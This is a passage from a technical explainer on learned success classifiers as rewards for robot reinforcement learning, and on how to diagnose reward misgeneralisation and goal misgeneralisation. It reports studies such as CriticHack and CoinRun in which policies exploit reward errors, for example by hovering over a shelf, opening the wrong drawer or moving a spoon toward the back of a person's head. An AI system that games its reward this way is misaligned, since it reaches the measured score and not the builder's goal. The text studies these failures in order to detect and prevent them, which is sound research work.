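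On the real robot, each task started with 80 success images. The person answered 25 queries for pushing a mug onto a coaster, 50 for draping a cloth over a box and 75 for putting a book on a shelf. This was at most 0.4% of the states in any run. The final policies had these success rates over ten trials:

| Task | Fixed classifier | Queries only | VICE only | VICE and queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
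| Mug on coaster | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
| Cloth over box | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Book on shelf | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |

Queries work differently when combined with VICE. All visited states are already negatives, so a query has an effect only when the person answers "yes", which adds a new success example. These additions partly correct VICE's false negatives. In the earlier shelf example, suppose 8 of the 80 success images show the left end and the person confirms 20 more images of it. The left end's share of the examples rises from 10% to 28%, which raises its best score from 0.17 to 0.36 if the policy still spends half its time there.

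Simulated tests gave similar results with only ten success images per task. VICE with queries opened a door nearly 100% of the time across five training runs, while the fixed classifier failed in four of the five, as did the true reward, which was given only on success. A correct reward can be too sparse to learn from, and Singh and colleagues suggest that their classifiers helped by giving higher scores to states near the goal. They encouraged this on two of the three simulated tasks by training the classifiers on blends of pairs of images, with the labels blended in the same proportion.

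More recent methods choose queries differently. SURE, described earlier, selects uncertain states for labeling. In *VLAW*, a person labels every real attempt while resetting the robot, with 50 attempts per type of task in each round. Guo and colleagues use the first round's labels to train the reward model. They don't mention updating it in the second round, when the policy is better and produces a different mix of attempts.

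When there are many goals, each query should include both the state and the goal. A policy trained by relabelling can get false rewards for goals it never pursued. AGILE's negatives don't cover these state-goal pairs, so the highest-scoring pairs among the relabelled transitions are also worth checking.

### Why false positives usually do more harm than misses

*The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) found that false positives in rewards from vision-language models harmed learning more than false negatives did.

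Consistent false positives can do more harm than random misses. If a classifier randomly misses 30% of successes, a real success still earns 0.7 on average and a failure earns 0, so the best policy is unchanged, although it takes longer to learn. But if the classifier always accepts an odd pose in which the cup is not on the shelf, the best policy can change. If the robot can reach that pose every time but puts the cup on the shelf in only 80% of attempts, the pose earns 1 per episode and the real task earns an average of 0.8. Longer training would then make the robot better at reaching the pose.

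This comparison assumes that misses are random. If the classifier instead rejects every cup at the left end of the shelf, the policy learns to use the right end. But if the classifier rejects every success the robot can reach, the policy learns nothing.

Temporary false positives may help. Depending on ρ, 20–50% of AGILE's early rewards were false, yet it learned faster than the same algorithm trained on the true reward alone. Bahdanau and colleagues suggest that the early false rewards acted as a curriculum, giving the agent easier targets until the classifier became stricter, but they didn't test this explanation separately. A fixed classifier, like the one in the CriticHack experiment, doesn't become stricter as the policy learns, so its false positives aren't corrected.

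### Rewarding only confident successes

A simple precaution is to give no reward when the score is below a threshold. In *Few-Shot Goal Inference for Visuomotor Learning and Planning*, Xie, Singh and colleagues (2018) trained a classifier that learns a new goal from five images of success. They chose the threshold on separate validation tasks and used the classifier's predicted probability as the reward above it.

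*VLAW* uses a stricter version to select imagined attempts for training. A vision-language model watches 16 frames of an attempt and answers whether the robot succeeded. Guo and colleagues first tried accepting its direct answers and compared them with human labels for 40 attempts:

| | Model answered "yes" | Model answered "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Real success | 15 | 7 |
| Real failure | 8 | 10 |

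The model accepted 44% of the failures, so about a third of the selected attempts would have been bad examples. Guo and colleagues then accepted an attempt only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8, which significantly reduced false positives.

A stricter threshold misses more successes. Suppose 275 of 500 imagined attempts succeed and 225 fail. At the rates in the table, direct answers would select about 188 successes and 100 failures. If a stricter threshold halved the share of successes accepted and lowered the false positive rate to 5%, it would select about 94 successes and 11 failures. Generating another 500 imagined attempts would replace the lost successes and take little time, but running 500 more attempts on a real robot could take days.

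After two rounds, *VLAW*'s policies succeeded in 86.8% of trials on average, up from 46.0%. Policies trained only on the real successful attempts reached 75.2%. *VLAW*'s policies did well with an imperfect reward model, but they had less opportunity to exploit it than in ordinary reinforcement learning, because *VLAW* generates attempts, keeps the accepted ones and trains the policy to imitate them. It doesn't reward the policy at every step for raising the score.

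A threshold can't block an exploit that scores 1.0. It is also hard to interpret if the reward model's training has changed what the score means. *Robometer* trains its success output on eight-frame clips of demonstrations, where the last frame counts as a success and the other seven as failures. It gives the two classes equal total weight so that failures don't dominate, which multiplies the predicted odds of success by seven. *Robometer* ends an episode during policy training at a score of 0.6, or odds of 1.5. For frames like those in the clips, the real odds would then be 1.5/7, a probability of about 18%. The builder should choose the threshold using labelled states from the current policy.

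To calibrate its success threshold, *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* scores a set of known successes and sets the threshold so that a new success passes with a chosen probability, such as 90%. This limits the rate of missed successes, but it does not guarantee any particular false positive rate, because the calibration set contains no failures.

The strictest classifier would accept only states that exactly match a stored success. It would give no false positives if the stored labels are right and the state contains everything the goal depends on, but it could reject nearly all correct states. In Bahdanau and colleagues' second set of tasks, an agent arranged blocks into shapes such as a line or a square. The 36 instructions had about 390 million correct final states, and their method, AGILE, trained on 100,000 of them. An exact-match reward based on those examples would accept about one correct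 state in 3,900. AGILE's learned reward could give false positives, but its agent made the correct arrangement in 58% of test episodes. The success rate was 92% with four blocks and 24% with eight.

Exact matching is more practical when a program can extract the relevant facts. A simulator can check whether the cup's recorded location is "shelf" and ignore the arm, the lighting and everything else. The robot still gets no reward until it succeeds, so it may need demonstrations or relabelling to start learning.

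Another option is to score only the final state of each episode. This matches the classifier's training data more closely and removes false rewards at earlier steps. But a single reward for up to 50 actions gives the learning algorithm little information about which of them helped. The policy can also change how its episodes end, so it may still reach a final pose that the classifier misclassifies.

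Final states don't always contain enough evidence either. *OSReward* (2026) tested models that judge whether computer-use agents have completed their tasks. On one benchmark, 88% of the judges' errors were false positives. On runs longer than 16 steps, the false positive rate rose from 20% to 37% and accuracy fell from 76% to 57%. The judges saw the last five screenshots, which aren't enough to confirm that a long task is complete. For example, the last screen may show a saved document but not whether the agent changed the right paragraph. Increasing the number of final screenshots from 1 to 16 didn't consistently improve accuracy.

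### Why hovering can earn more than finishing

These precautions all assume that the score measures whether the goal holds now. In the earlier example with outcome probabilities as rewards and episodes of fixed length, hovering earned as much as setting the cup down. If the episode instead ends as soon as the cup is on the shelf, hovering earns far more. A robot that holds the cup above the shelf, where the probability is 0.9, collects this much over 50 steps with a discount factor of 0.99:

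0.9 × (1 − 0.99^50) / (1 − 0.99) ≈ 35.5

When the learned score is used as the reward at every step, a robot that puts the cup down at once gets a single reward of 1, and then the episode ends. If the robot holds the cup just above the target instead, it keeps collecting rewards that can add up to more than 1, so it learns to hover.

The score of 0.9 was correct for the policy that produced the training data, because that policy usually went on to finish. If a new policy always hovers, its probability of finishing is 0, but a frozen classifier still returns 0.9. Retraining the classifier on the new policy's outcomes would eventually remove the reward for hovering, but only after the robot had learned to hover.

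A confidence threshold of 0.8 wouldn't help here, because the score exceeds it at every step of hovering. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* proposes giving a reward of 1 only the first time the score exceeds the threshold. Hovering would then earn a total of 1 from this false positive, far less than 35.5 but still as much as finishing.

Potential-based shaping solves the problem for outcome probabilities. Ng, Harada and Russell published the technique in 1999. It keeps a separate reward r for real success and adds the discounted change in a function Φ, called the potential:

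r′_t = r_t + γ Φ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t)

The builder can use the outcome probability as Φ. Moving from a state with a potential of 0.3 to one with 0.9 earns 0.99 × 0.9 − 0.3, or 0.59, before the robot has finished. Staying at 0.9 costs 0.009 per step. When the rewards are added up over an episode, each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the two cancel:

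Σ γ^t [ γ Φ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t) ] = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0)

If the potential is 0 at the end of every episode, only −Φ(s_0) remains. The policy can't change the starting state, so shaping changes every policy's total by the same amount and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. If the episode starts with the cup above the shelf, hovering until time runs out earns −0.9, while finishing at once earns 1 − 0.9, or 0.1. The difference is 1, the same as without shaping.

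The reward r must still identify real success, because the shaping terms add up to the same total whatever the robot does. A false positive in r is as harmful as before, while an error in Φ can slow learning but doesn't change which policy is best. If one classifier supplies both r and Φ, the builder needs to check its "holds now" output separately.

The potential must also be 0 at the end of the episode, including when time runs out. Suppose the final hovering state keeps its potential of 0.9. Hovering for 50 steps then earns 0.99^50 × 0.9 − 0.9, or about −0.36. If an attempt to put the cup down has only a 40% chance of success and ends the episode either way, it earns 0.4 − 0.9, or −0.5, on average. The robot would hover, although trying is better under the true reward. If the time limit is part of the task, the policy should also take the remaining time as an input.

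The shaping term must use the same discount factor as the learning algorithm, and the same version of the classifier for both potentials. Leaving out the discount and rewarding the plain change in score creates a small incentive to repeat work. Suppose the discount factor is 0.99 and a robot lifts a cup, raising the score from 0.2 to 0.9, then puts it back on the table five steps later, returning the score to 0.2. The robot gains 0.7 immediately and loses only 0.7 × 0.99^5 in discounted terms, so it gains about 0.034 overall each time it does this.

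## Finding the cause when a trained policy does the wrong thing

A robot that keeps leaving the cup in the wrong place may have a bad classifier, or a bad policy despite a good classifier. Labelling more intermediate states takes hours of a person's time, and it won't help if the classifier already gives the right reward.

### Four causes

To tell the causes apart, a builder needs three values for the same state: whether the goal actually holds, f_g(s); the label the labelling procedure would give, y(s, g); and the classifier's score, p(s, g).

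Wrong labels, or misspecification, mean that y differs from f_g. Suppose the people who label the cup robot's episodes see only the view from a front camera, in which a cup held in front of the shelf appears to be standing on the shelf. They give that state the label 1. A classifier that learns their labels perfectly will reward the robot for holding the cup there.

In reward misgeneralisation, the labels are right and the classifier fits them, but p differs from f_g on states unlike the labelled ones. The classifier that learned "arm withdrawn" is an example.

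Goal misgeneralisation is a fault in the policy. The reward was correct throughout training and the policy learned to earn it, but in new situations it competently does something else. If the target shelf was always on the left during training, the robot may have learned to put cups on the left. When the builder moves the target to the right, the robot still places the cup neatly on the left shelf, and the classifier correctly scores the result 0.

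Failure to learn means that the reward is right but the policy can't do the task. The robot drops the cup, or it never reaches the shelf and so never gets a reward to learn from. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) distinguish this from goal misgeneralisation, a term they use only if the policy could achieve the intended goal in the new setting, for example after a little extra tuning. When they flipped an agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which they don't count as pursuing a wrong goal.

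These causes can also occur together, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out for misspecification and goal misgeneralisation. Fixing only one may then leave the behaviour mostly unchanged.

### Different names for the same fault

Papers classify and name these errors differently. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) uses "reward misgeneralization" for a bad reward model learned from correct labels. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) calls much the same thing "reward misidentification", and *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls it "reward confusion". Amin and colleagues use "reward misspecification" when the model has learned a coincidence in the demonstrations, and reserve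 "misgeneralization" for arbitrary values on new objects.

Other definitions are broader. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) calls a reward misspecified whenever it fails to rank outcomes as the true objective does, which covers both wrong labels and reward misgeneralisation. It also lists goal misgeneralisation among the terms closely related to reward hacking. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a policy that plans using its own reward model. If that model is biased, better planning makes the policy pursue the wrong goal more competently, and the paper counts this as goal misgeneralisation. It's safest to ignore the name and check whether the labels, the reward or the policy was wrong.

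### Three tests, in order

The builder starts with the test that takes the least work, collecting episodes where the trained policy failed, along with some real successes, and scoring both sets with the learned reward. People then label a sample of the same states twice, once under the original labelling instructions and once with every camera view and as much time as they need.

If failed episodes receive as much learned reward as successful ones, or more, the reward is at fault, and the two sets of labels show whether the labelling procedure caused the error. If the failed episodes receive clearly less, the policy failed to find a better option. The episodes should come from situations in which the policy trained, because a classifier's errors elsewhere can't have affected the policy.

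Next, the builder retrains the policy with the true reward, using the same starting policy, training situations and number of episodes. The true reward can come from a simulator or, on a real robot, from a person or an extra sensor. Changing the training situations as well would spoil the test, because more varied situations can fix goal misgeneralisation even when the reward stays the same.

The last test changes only the suspected cue. If the cue is "arm withdrawn", the builder photographs the same cup on the same shelf, once with the arm withdrawn and once with it still in place.

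| Test | Wrong labels | Reward misgeneralisation | Goal misgeneralisation | Failure to learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward for failed episodes | High | High | Low | Low |
| Label under the original instructions | Success | Failure | Failure | Failure |
| Retraining with the true reward | Removes the fault | Removes the fault | Fault remains | Fault usually remains |
| Changing the suspected cue | Changes people's labels | Changes the score | Changes what the policy does | No consistent effect |

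Tien and colleagues ran all three tests on simulated robot arms. A program compared whole trajectories using the true reward, so the labels contained no systematic error, and a network learned from about 52,000 comparisons to give a reward at each step. The researchers then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward, and scored both policies with both rewards:

| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Learned reward: policy trained on it / on true reward | True reward: same two policies | Success: same two policies |
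|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 45.0 / 3.4 | −42.7 / −5.6 | 10% / 83% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 277.2 / 124.0 | −27.4 / 128.9 | 60% / 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 16.6 / 10.3 | −47.2 / 248.4 | 1% / 97% |

On every task, the policy that did worse received the higher learned reward, so reinforcement learning had succeeded in optimising that reward. The high success rates of policies trained on the true reward show that the tasks were learnable. The remaining explanation is that the learned reward misgeneralised.

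The network learned a different misleading cue in each task. In most feeding trajectories the spoon approached from the front, so the network learned to reward a smaller signed distance between spoon and mouth when it should have used the absolute distance. As a result, the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head. In the reaching task, the arm folded up and spun. Tien and colleagues removed joint angles and velocities from the network's input, since the true reward doesn't depend on them, and the policy improved drastically. Accuracy on held-out comparisons rose only slightly, so it would have been a poor measure of the improvement.

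A useful extension of the retraining test is to train a fresh policy on the frozen learned reward. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) found that a reward can look fine with the policy trained alongside it but fail to train a new policy from scratch. This matters for any classifier that the builder kept correcting during training, because the corrections cover states that one policy visited. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), however, new policies trained on rewards corrected by feedback came close to the best possible performance in three simulated environments, though in one of them, glucose monitoring, performance got worse when training ran much longer than it had during the repair.

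### CriticHack: more successes and more wrong drawers

*CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied a robot that was getting better at its task while getting worse in another way. The robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm. The upper drawer was already partly open. A trial counted as a wrong-object failure if the robot failed the task and pulled the upper drawer more than 20 mm further.

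The starting policy had learned from demonstrations and had never trained on a learned reward. In the main experiment, Robometer received eight frames from each attempt, and its success probability at the last frame was the reward for the whole attempt. Each training run used 40 rounds of 126 attempts. As a control, Luo and colleagues trained the same starting policy in the same way on the simulator's own measure of completion, which is how far the middle drawer ended up open, capped at 54 mm. They tested every policy on the same 512 simulated starts, then ran some of the policies on a real arm for 120 trials per condition:

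| Reward used in training | Success, simulation | Wrong drawer, simulation | Success, real robot | Wrong drawer, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| RoboReward-8B | 23.1% | 25.7% | – | – |
| Simulator's completion signal | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer on re-rendered frames | 31.3% | 16.0% | 18.3% | 10.8% |

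Training on Robometer raised success by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-object failures by 10.9. Training on the completion signal raised success by 13.9 points, and its 1.6-point rise in wrong-object failures was well within the margin of error. Wrong-object failures rose in all five Robometer runs and again in three additional runs. The starting policy already opened the wrong drawer at times, but only the reward differed between the two kinds of training, so the extra wrong-object failures under Robometer must have come from the reward. The completion-signal control also rules out failure to learn as the cause.

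Luo and colleagues then took 3,584 recorded attempts and changed only the suspected cue, the instruction that Robometer received. When the instruction named the top drawer, attempts that had opened the middle drawer still scored higher on average (0.75) than those that had opened the top one (0.60). With the instruction "pick up the cup", all scores fell to about 0.01 or 0.02. Robometer's score therefore depended on the kind of task but hardly on which drawer the instruction named.

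To compute the re-rendered reward, the simulator takes the frames from each attempt, moves every object that the instruction doesn't name back to where it started, and renders the frames again for Robometer to score. An attempt that opened only the upper drawer then looks like one that opened nothing. Policies trained on these scores did about as well as those trained on the completion signal. Re-rendering the frames without moving the objects back didn't help, so the improvement came from the reset.

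This looks like reward misgeneralisation. Luo and colleagues trace it to training data that lacks attempts at the same action on another object, and they recommend adding such attempts as hard negatives. Wrong labels could also be a cause. To rule them out, someone would have to check how any such attempts already in Robometer's training data are labelled.

### Why both standard checks passed

Developers commonly check that a reward model separates successes from failures and that the policy's success rate rises during training. Robometer passed both checks.

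On the starting policy's attempts, a randomly chosen success outscored a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. But 352 of the 424 failures were attempts that opened neither drawer far enough to count, and successes beat those 91.4% of the time. Against the 72 wrong-object failures, successes won only 53.9% of the time, which is barely better than chance. The overall figure is a weighted average of the two:

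(72/424) × 0.539 + (352/424) × 0.914 = 0.85

The errors that mattered made up only 17% of the failures, so they had little effect on the total.

The success rate rose because the two outcomes grew together, at the expense of the low-scoring failures. Successes had an average score of 0.64 and wrong-object failures 0.61, while the average over all attempts was 0.32. Luo and colleagues explain the result with a standard formula for a policy that maximises reward minus a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the starting policy. If p_0(c) is the starting share of outcome c, its new share is:

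p_β(c) = p_0(c) · E[ exp(r/β) | c ] / E[ exp(r/β) ]

When the penalty is strong, an outcome becomes more common if its average reward is above the average for all attempts. Wrong-object failures can become more common even if they score lower than successes, because they only have to outscore the attempts they replace, most of which were poor. In a separate set of runs from another starting policy, training turned 302 attempts that had achieved nothing into successes and 189 into wrong-object failures, while only 45 successes became wrong-object failures.

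The formula is approximate here because training also produces behaviour that the starting policy never showed. Even so, reweighting the starting policy's attempts predicted increases of 9.7 points in success and 7.2 points in wrong-object failures. The measured increases over all eight runs were 10.0 and 10.2 points.

Luo and colleagues also made predictions before training, in a task where the robot had to stack a red cube but could stack a decoy instead. The policy tended to choose a cube by its position, so the main alternative to a decoy stack was a correct stack, and decoy stacks would become more common only if they scored higher. Robometer scored decoy stacks higher than correct ones in one of three arrangements. Training raised the rate of decoy stacks from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and eliminated them in the other two.

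A builder can run this check before training, using one set of attempts by the starting policy (120 to 512 in these experiments) with outcomes labelled by a person or simulator. The builder compares the average reward for each kind of failure with the average reward for the attempts that failure would replace. The check was right in all nine studies, and in seven of them the researchers had made the prediction before training.

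### From the wrong drawer to the wrong time step

The reward errors in CriticHack concern objects rather than time steps. In the main experiment, the policy received one reward at the end of each attempt, so the learned reward was never applied to earlier states. The results are direct evidence that a policy can exploit a learned reward's errors, but not that training a reward on final states causes errors earlier in an episode.

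One variant did use intermediate scores, following Robometer's published recipe, which adds a progress reward at each step and ends the episode once the success probability exceeds 0.6. Success rose by 5.7 points, and wrong-object failures rose by 11.1 points. In a related set of attempts, the stopping test accepted 89% of wrong-object failures but only 73% of successes. The error was still about which drawer the robot had opened, but it could now also affect the reward through the stopping test.

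The check also works for rewards given at every step if the builder compares totals for whole episodes. Suppose 70 of the cup robot's first 100 episodes achieve nothing and collect a total reward of 1 each, 15 hover above the shelf and collect 12 each, and 15 succeed and collect 14 each. The average is 4.6. Hovering earns less than success but far more than the average, so training will probably make both more common at first. The success rate would then rise, and a builder who watched only that rate could miss the increase in hovering.

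The breakdown of accuracy carries over too, and is another reason to score near-successes separately.

### The coin experiment: a correct reward and the wrong goal

The best-known example of goal misgeneralisation has no learned reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. The agent's only reward was 10, for touching the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers put it in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end.

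The first test in the procedure gives a low reward for these episodes, as expected for goal misgeneralisation. Retraining with the true reward changes nothing, because the agent was already trained on it. Changing the cue works. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels made the agent go for it far more reliably.

A success rate can hide this fault as well. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the same way still got the coin in 59.1% of levels with random placement, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent, because it often ran into the coin on its way. The paper suggests that the small difference may come from better avoidance of monsters and lava, since the trained agent didn't seek out the coin and kept moving right, past it.

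The coin agent also had a faulty critic, the network that estimates how much reward will follow from the current state and guides the policy during training. The critic gave high values near the end of the level whether or not a coin was there. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall passable, the policy ran through it all 114 times it got there, even though the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. Although both had trained on the same correct reward, the critic had learned to assign high value to the wall while the policy had learned to move right. Finding that a classifier relies on some cue therefore doesn't show that the policy relies on it too.

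Goal misgeneralisation can also depend on episode length. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples in a grid where monsters chased it and shields gave protection. In training episodes of 25 steps, monsters were nearly always present, so collecting shields was useful. In episodes of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields, which were now useless. An agent trained on episodes of 100 steps didn't have this problem. A cup robot trained on short episodes could fail similarly late in a long one, even with a perfect classifier.

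*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) reproduces the effect in language models. The correct answer was always in position A during training, so the models learned to choose position A even though the reward was right every time.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) attributes such cases to training in which situations that distinguish the two goals are rare. A policy with the wrong goal then loses almost no reward on average, so ordinary training does little to correct it. The paper proposes concentrating training on the situations where the policy falls furthest short of the best possible reward. In experiments, this method was more robust but still sometimes produced a policy with the wrong goal.

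In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) investigated which goal an agent will learn. They trained 108 agents to reach an object of a given shape and colour in a maze, most of them on two different objects in turn, then offered each agent pairs of objects. The choices were consistent enough that, for 90% of the pairs left out of the fit, a single score per object predicted which one an agent would choose more often. Shape usually mattered more than colour, and preferences from the first stage of training persisted after the second, even for features that the second goal didn't have.

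That persistence can distort the retraining test, because a faulty policy that continues training on the true reward may keep its old behaviour, which would look like goal misgeneralisation. Retraining should start from a copy of the policy saved before the learned reward was in use, as in the main CriticHack experiment.

### The argument from endpoint errors, premise by premise

The case for expecting reward misgeneralisation from endpoint training has four premises:

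1. A good fit on final states leaves several reward functions open.
2. Training picks one of them, and it may be a wrong one.
3. The policy reaches states where that function differs from the right one.
4. The difference changes which behaviour earns the most reward.

The first premise is the most secure because "holds now" and the outcome probability agree on every final state, so no number of correctly labelled final states can distinguish them. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) adds another ambiguity. Labels that happen always to be correct fit both "predict the correct label" and "predict the label a person would give", and these can differ on new inputs. The premise weakens as the final states become more varied, because each new kind can rule out some candidates.

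The second premise is open to doubt because the single function that training returns may not be a bad one. Tien and colleagues' networks learned bad reward functions on all three tasks. IMAGINE's object-based classifier evidently learned a good one, since it had an F1 score of 0.98 on known goals at any time step. Its input was a list of object properties, whereas images contain many more coincidences that a network could learn. Brown and Young's results suggest that salience helps determine which feature is learned, but they studied policies in simple mazes, and nobody can yet reliably predict which rule a reward classifier for a real robot will learn.

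The third premise depends on the policy and on how long it trains. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, proved that reward errors on sufficiently improbable outputs hardly affect training. Their proof covers a simplified policy that picks one complete output for a single prompt. Let Z be the outputs with wrong rewards and Δ the largest error among them. If B is the largest length of the vectors that represent the outputs, the policies trained on the wrong and right rewards stay within a distance ε of each other up to training time T, provided that the starting probability of Z is at most:

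2ε / ( Δ · exp(10 B² T) )

With B = 1, Δ = 1, ε = 0.05 and T = 1, this is about one in 220,000. Doubling T makes it about one in five billion. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so more common errors may also be harmless. But as training continues, the guarantee quickly becomes limited to much rarer errors, which fits the earlier example of an odd pose that grows from 0.1% of visited states to about half. Errors on intermediate states are worse, since a policy moving the cup to the shelf can hardly avoid holding the cup above the shelf.

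The fourth premise fails more often than one might expect. Shang and colleagues show that an error usually does no harm if the wrong reward is still below the policy's starting average, because training moves away from that output anyway, unless the output is really among the best. Scoring mediocre outputs too low can even help when the policy is much more likely to produce them than excellent ones, because rewarding them can stall the policy there for a long time. For the cup robot, a classifier that gives 0.1 to a cup on the floor is wrong but probably harmless if the average reward is 0.3. Giving 0.9 to a cup above the shelf is more likely to do harm, because that reward is above the average.

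A low average error doesn't rule out the learned reward as the cause either. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri and colleagues, 2025) shows that low prediction error doesn't guarantee low regret after optimisation, where regret is how much less reward a policy gets than the best possible policy. For example, the odd pose makes up 0.1% of the data, so it adds at most 0.001 to the average error, but a policy that stays in it gets a high learned reward and no true reward.

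Guaranteeing a policy's performance requires a limit on the learned reward's error in every state. If the learned reward is never off by more than δ, the policy that maximises it loses at most 2δ per step, because its own reward may be overstated by δ and the best policy's may be understated by δ. A low average error gives such a limit only if every state is common enough in the data. If each state makes up at least 0.1% of the data, keeping δ below 0.01 requires an average error below 0.00001. When the data contains only final states, many states never appear in it, so even an average error of zero doesn't limit the error in those states.

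A wrong reward can still produce the right behaviour by luck. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) trained reward models on an expert's moves in simple grid worlds and found that one model had learned something quite different from the true reward. Adding a second goal block distorted the model's outputs, but the model still produced a good policy. In another version of the world, with an object that destroys the goal, the same learned reward would send the agent straight to that object, and the agent would receive a true reward of 0.
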